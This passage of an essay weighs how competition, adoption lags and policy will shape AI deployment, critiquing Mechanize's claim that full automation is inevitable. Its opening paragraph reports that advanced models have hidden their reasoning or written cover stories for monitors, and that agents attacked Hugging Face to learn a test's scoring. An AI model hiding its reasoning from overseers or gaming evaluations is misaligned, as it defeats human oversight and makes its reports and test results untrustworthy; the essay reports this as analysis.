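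Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to look for such motives. But according to Mills' sources, researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Sales figures don't reveal such motives either, and nobody could have predicted from them that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored.

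Competition affects AI systems' motives indirectly, by changing how developers train them. Customers pay for agents that can finish long jobs, and reinforcement learning is a good way to produce such agents, so a forecaster can predict that developers will use a lot of it. But predicting the resulting motives requires help from people who study training.

### A destination without a date

A correct forecast may still describe only where a market will settle, not when. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. So four years after the release of ChatGPT, most firms still don't use AI, including many that could probably benefit from it.

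Firms that adopt AI may also take a long time to benefit much from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't keep pace with coding either. Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because design, testing and approval would take as long as before.

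*What will be left for us to work on?* claims that the slowest phase of adoption, in which organisations change their structure, takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. *Automation As Colonization Wave* attributes the delay to companies that have built all their processes around people and would have to rethink them. A forecaster who looks only at costs could therefore expect a change too early. The same paper adds that a crisis can suddenly speed up the use of existing technology, so a forecaster who extrapolates from slow adoption could expect a change too late.

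The technology may also change before the market settles. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, argues that recent technological change has been too fast for competition to select the best institutions for any one level of technology. If firms need ten years to find the best way to use this year's agents, they will replace those agents long before they find it.

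A forecast without a date can still be useful. A safety researcher who has time to develop only one of two precautions needs to know which design will spread first, but may not need to know the year.

### Stories that fit any outcome

An ingenious forecaster can explain any result after it happens, for example by concluding that mistakes must be expensive if firms keep their human reviewers, or cheap if firms drop the reviewers. Hanson's premise that emulated brains would arrive before other capable AI was at least clear enough to test, and it turned out to be wrong.

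A usable forecast should state the rival designs, the cost difference between them, who pays, the time allowed, and what would refute it. For example, a prediction in January 2025 that open-weight models would handle most of OpenRouter's tokens by December, because they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, would have met this standard. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from the AI company Mechanize, does not meet it. The essay claims that agents able to replace workers completely are inevitable because they will be far more competitive in the long run than tools that assist workers.

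| | Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rival designs | Open-weight and closed models with equal scores | Agents that replace workers and tools that assist them |
| Cost difference | About 90% | Large, but without a figure |
| Who pays | OpenRouter's customers | Companies and nations in general |
| Time allowed | Until December 2025 | "The long run" |
| What would refute it | A share below half | Nothing specific |

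The forecast about open-weight models would have been wrong, since their share in December was only about a quarter. The error would still have been useful, because it would have shown that customers were paying for something other than test scores. A forecaster who added this explanation afterwards would deserve no credit for it, but could use it to predict which kinds of work should move to open-weight models first.

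It is much harder to imagine what could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. They write that bans and other barriers will "only delay the inevitable". They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. That may be true, but it means even a ban that has held for decades doesn't count against them.

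A forecast can fail the test and still be true, and a narrower version of this one could pass. It could predict, for example, that by the end of 2029 most large American insurers will settle simple car claims without an employee reading them, because reading a claim will cost the insurer $20 and prevent only $5 of errors. If most of those insurers still had employees read simple car claims in 2030, the forecast would be wrong.

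### Whether policy can change the result

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argue that people can obstruct its course but not redirect it. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way to produce aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Governments also tried and failed to contain the printing press, industrial machinery and strong encryption. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by advertising for engineers.

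Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that someone will build a technology once its parts exist, but much weaker evidence about which version will spread. David calls the inventor of the QWERTY machine the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so the typewriter was probably inevitable, though a different keyboard could probably have spread instead.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can still influence which technologies come first. The order could matter a great deal, for example if reliable ways to monitor agents arrived before agents that could hide what they were doing.

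Economists who want to steer AI often start with prices. Daron Acemoglu has argued that American tax law encourages too much automation by taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a worker with AI tools costs a firm $40,000 a year plus $10,000 in payroll taxes, and an AI agent that does the same job costs $45,000, untaxed. The firm will choose the agent, but it would keep the worker if the same tax rate applied to both. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that governments should favour technologies that raise the demand for labour when it is too costly to compensate the losers in other ways.

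Taxes can't do much about a very large difference in cost. If the agent's price falls to $5,000, a country that bans it will pay at least eight times as much as its neighbours for the same work. Assadi describes how farming may have spread because groups that didn't farm were at a similar disadvantage. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it.

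He names three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defences so strong that a country could safely ignore its rivals. Suppose a world government has a 30% chance, coordination has a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defences have a 20% chance if there is neither. The chance that none of the three exists is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39%. We can rule out a future that almost nobody would have chosen only if we are very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

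Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer. Assadi cites this as a competitive disadvantage that countries have accepted for a long time. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize answer that nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric power work about as well for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

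Governments may have more influence over AI than Mechanize suggests, because many AI designs are close substitutes. An agent that keeps a full record of its actions can do nearly the same work, at nearly the same price, as one that doesn't. A government could probably require such records without putting its firms at much of a disadvantage. It would do better to act early, since Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily change a market once it has locked in to one technology.
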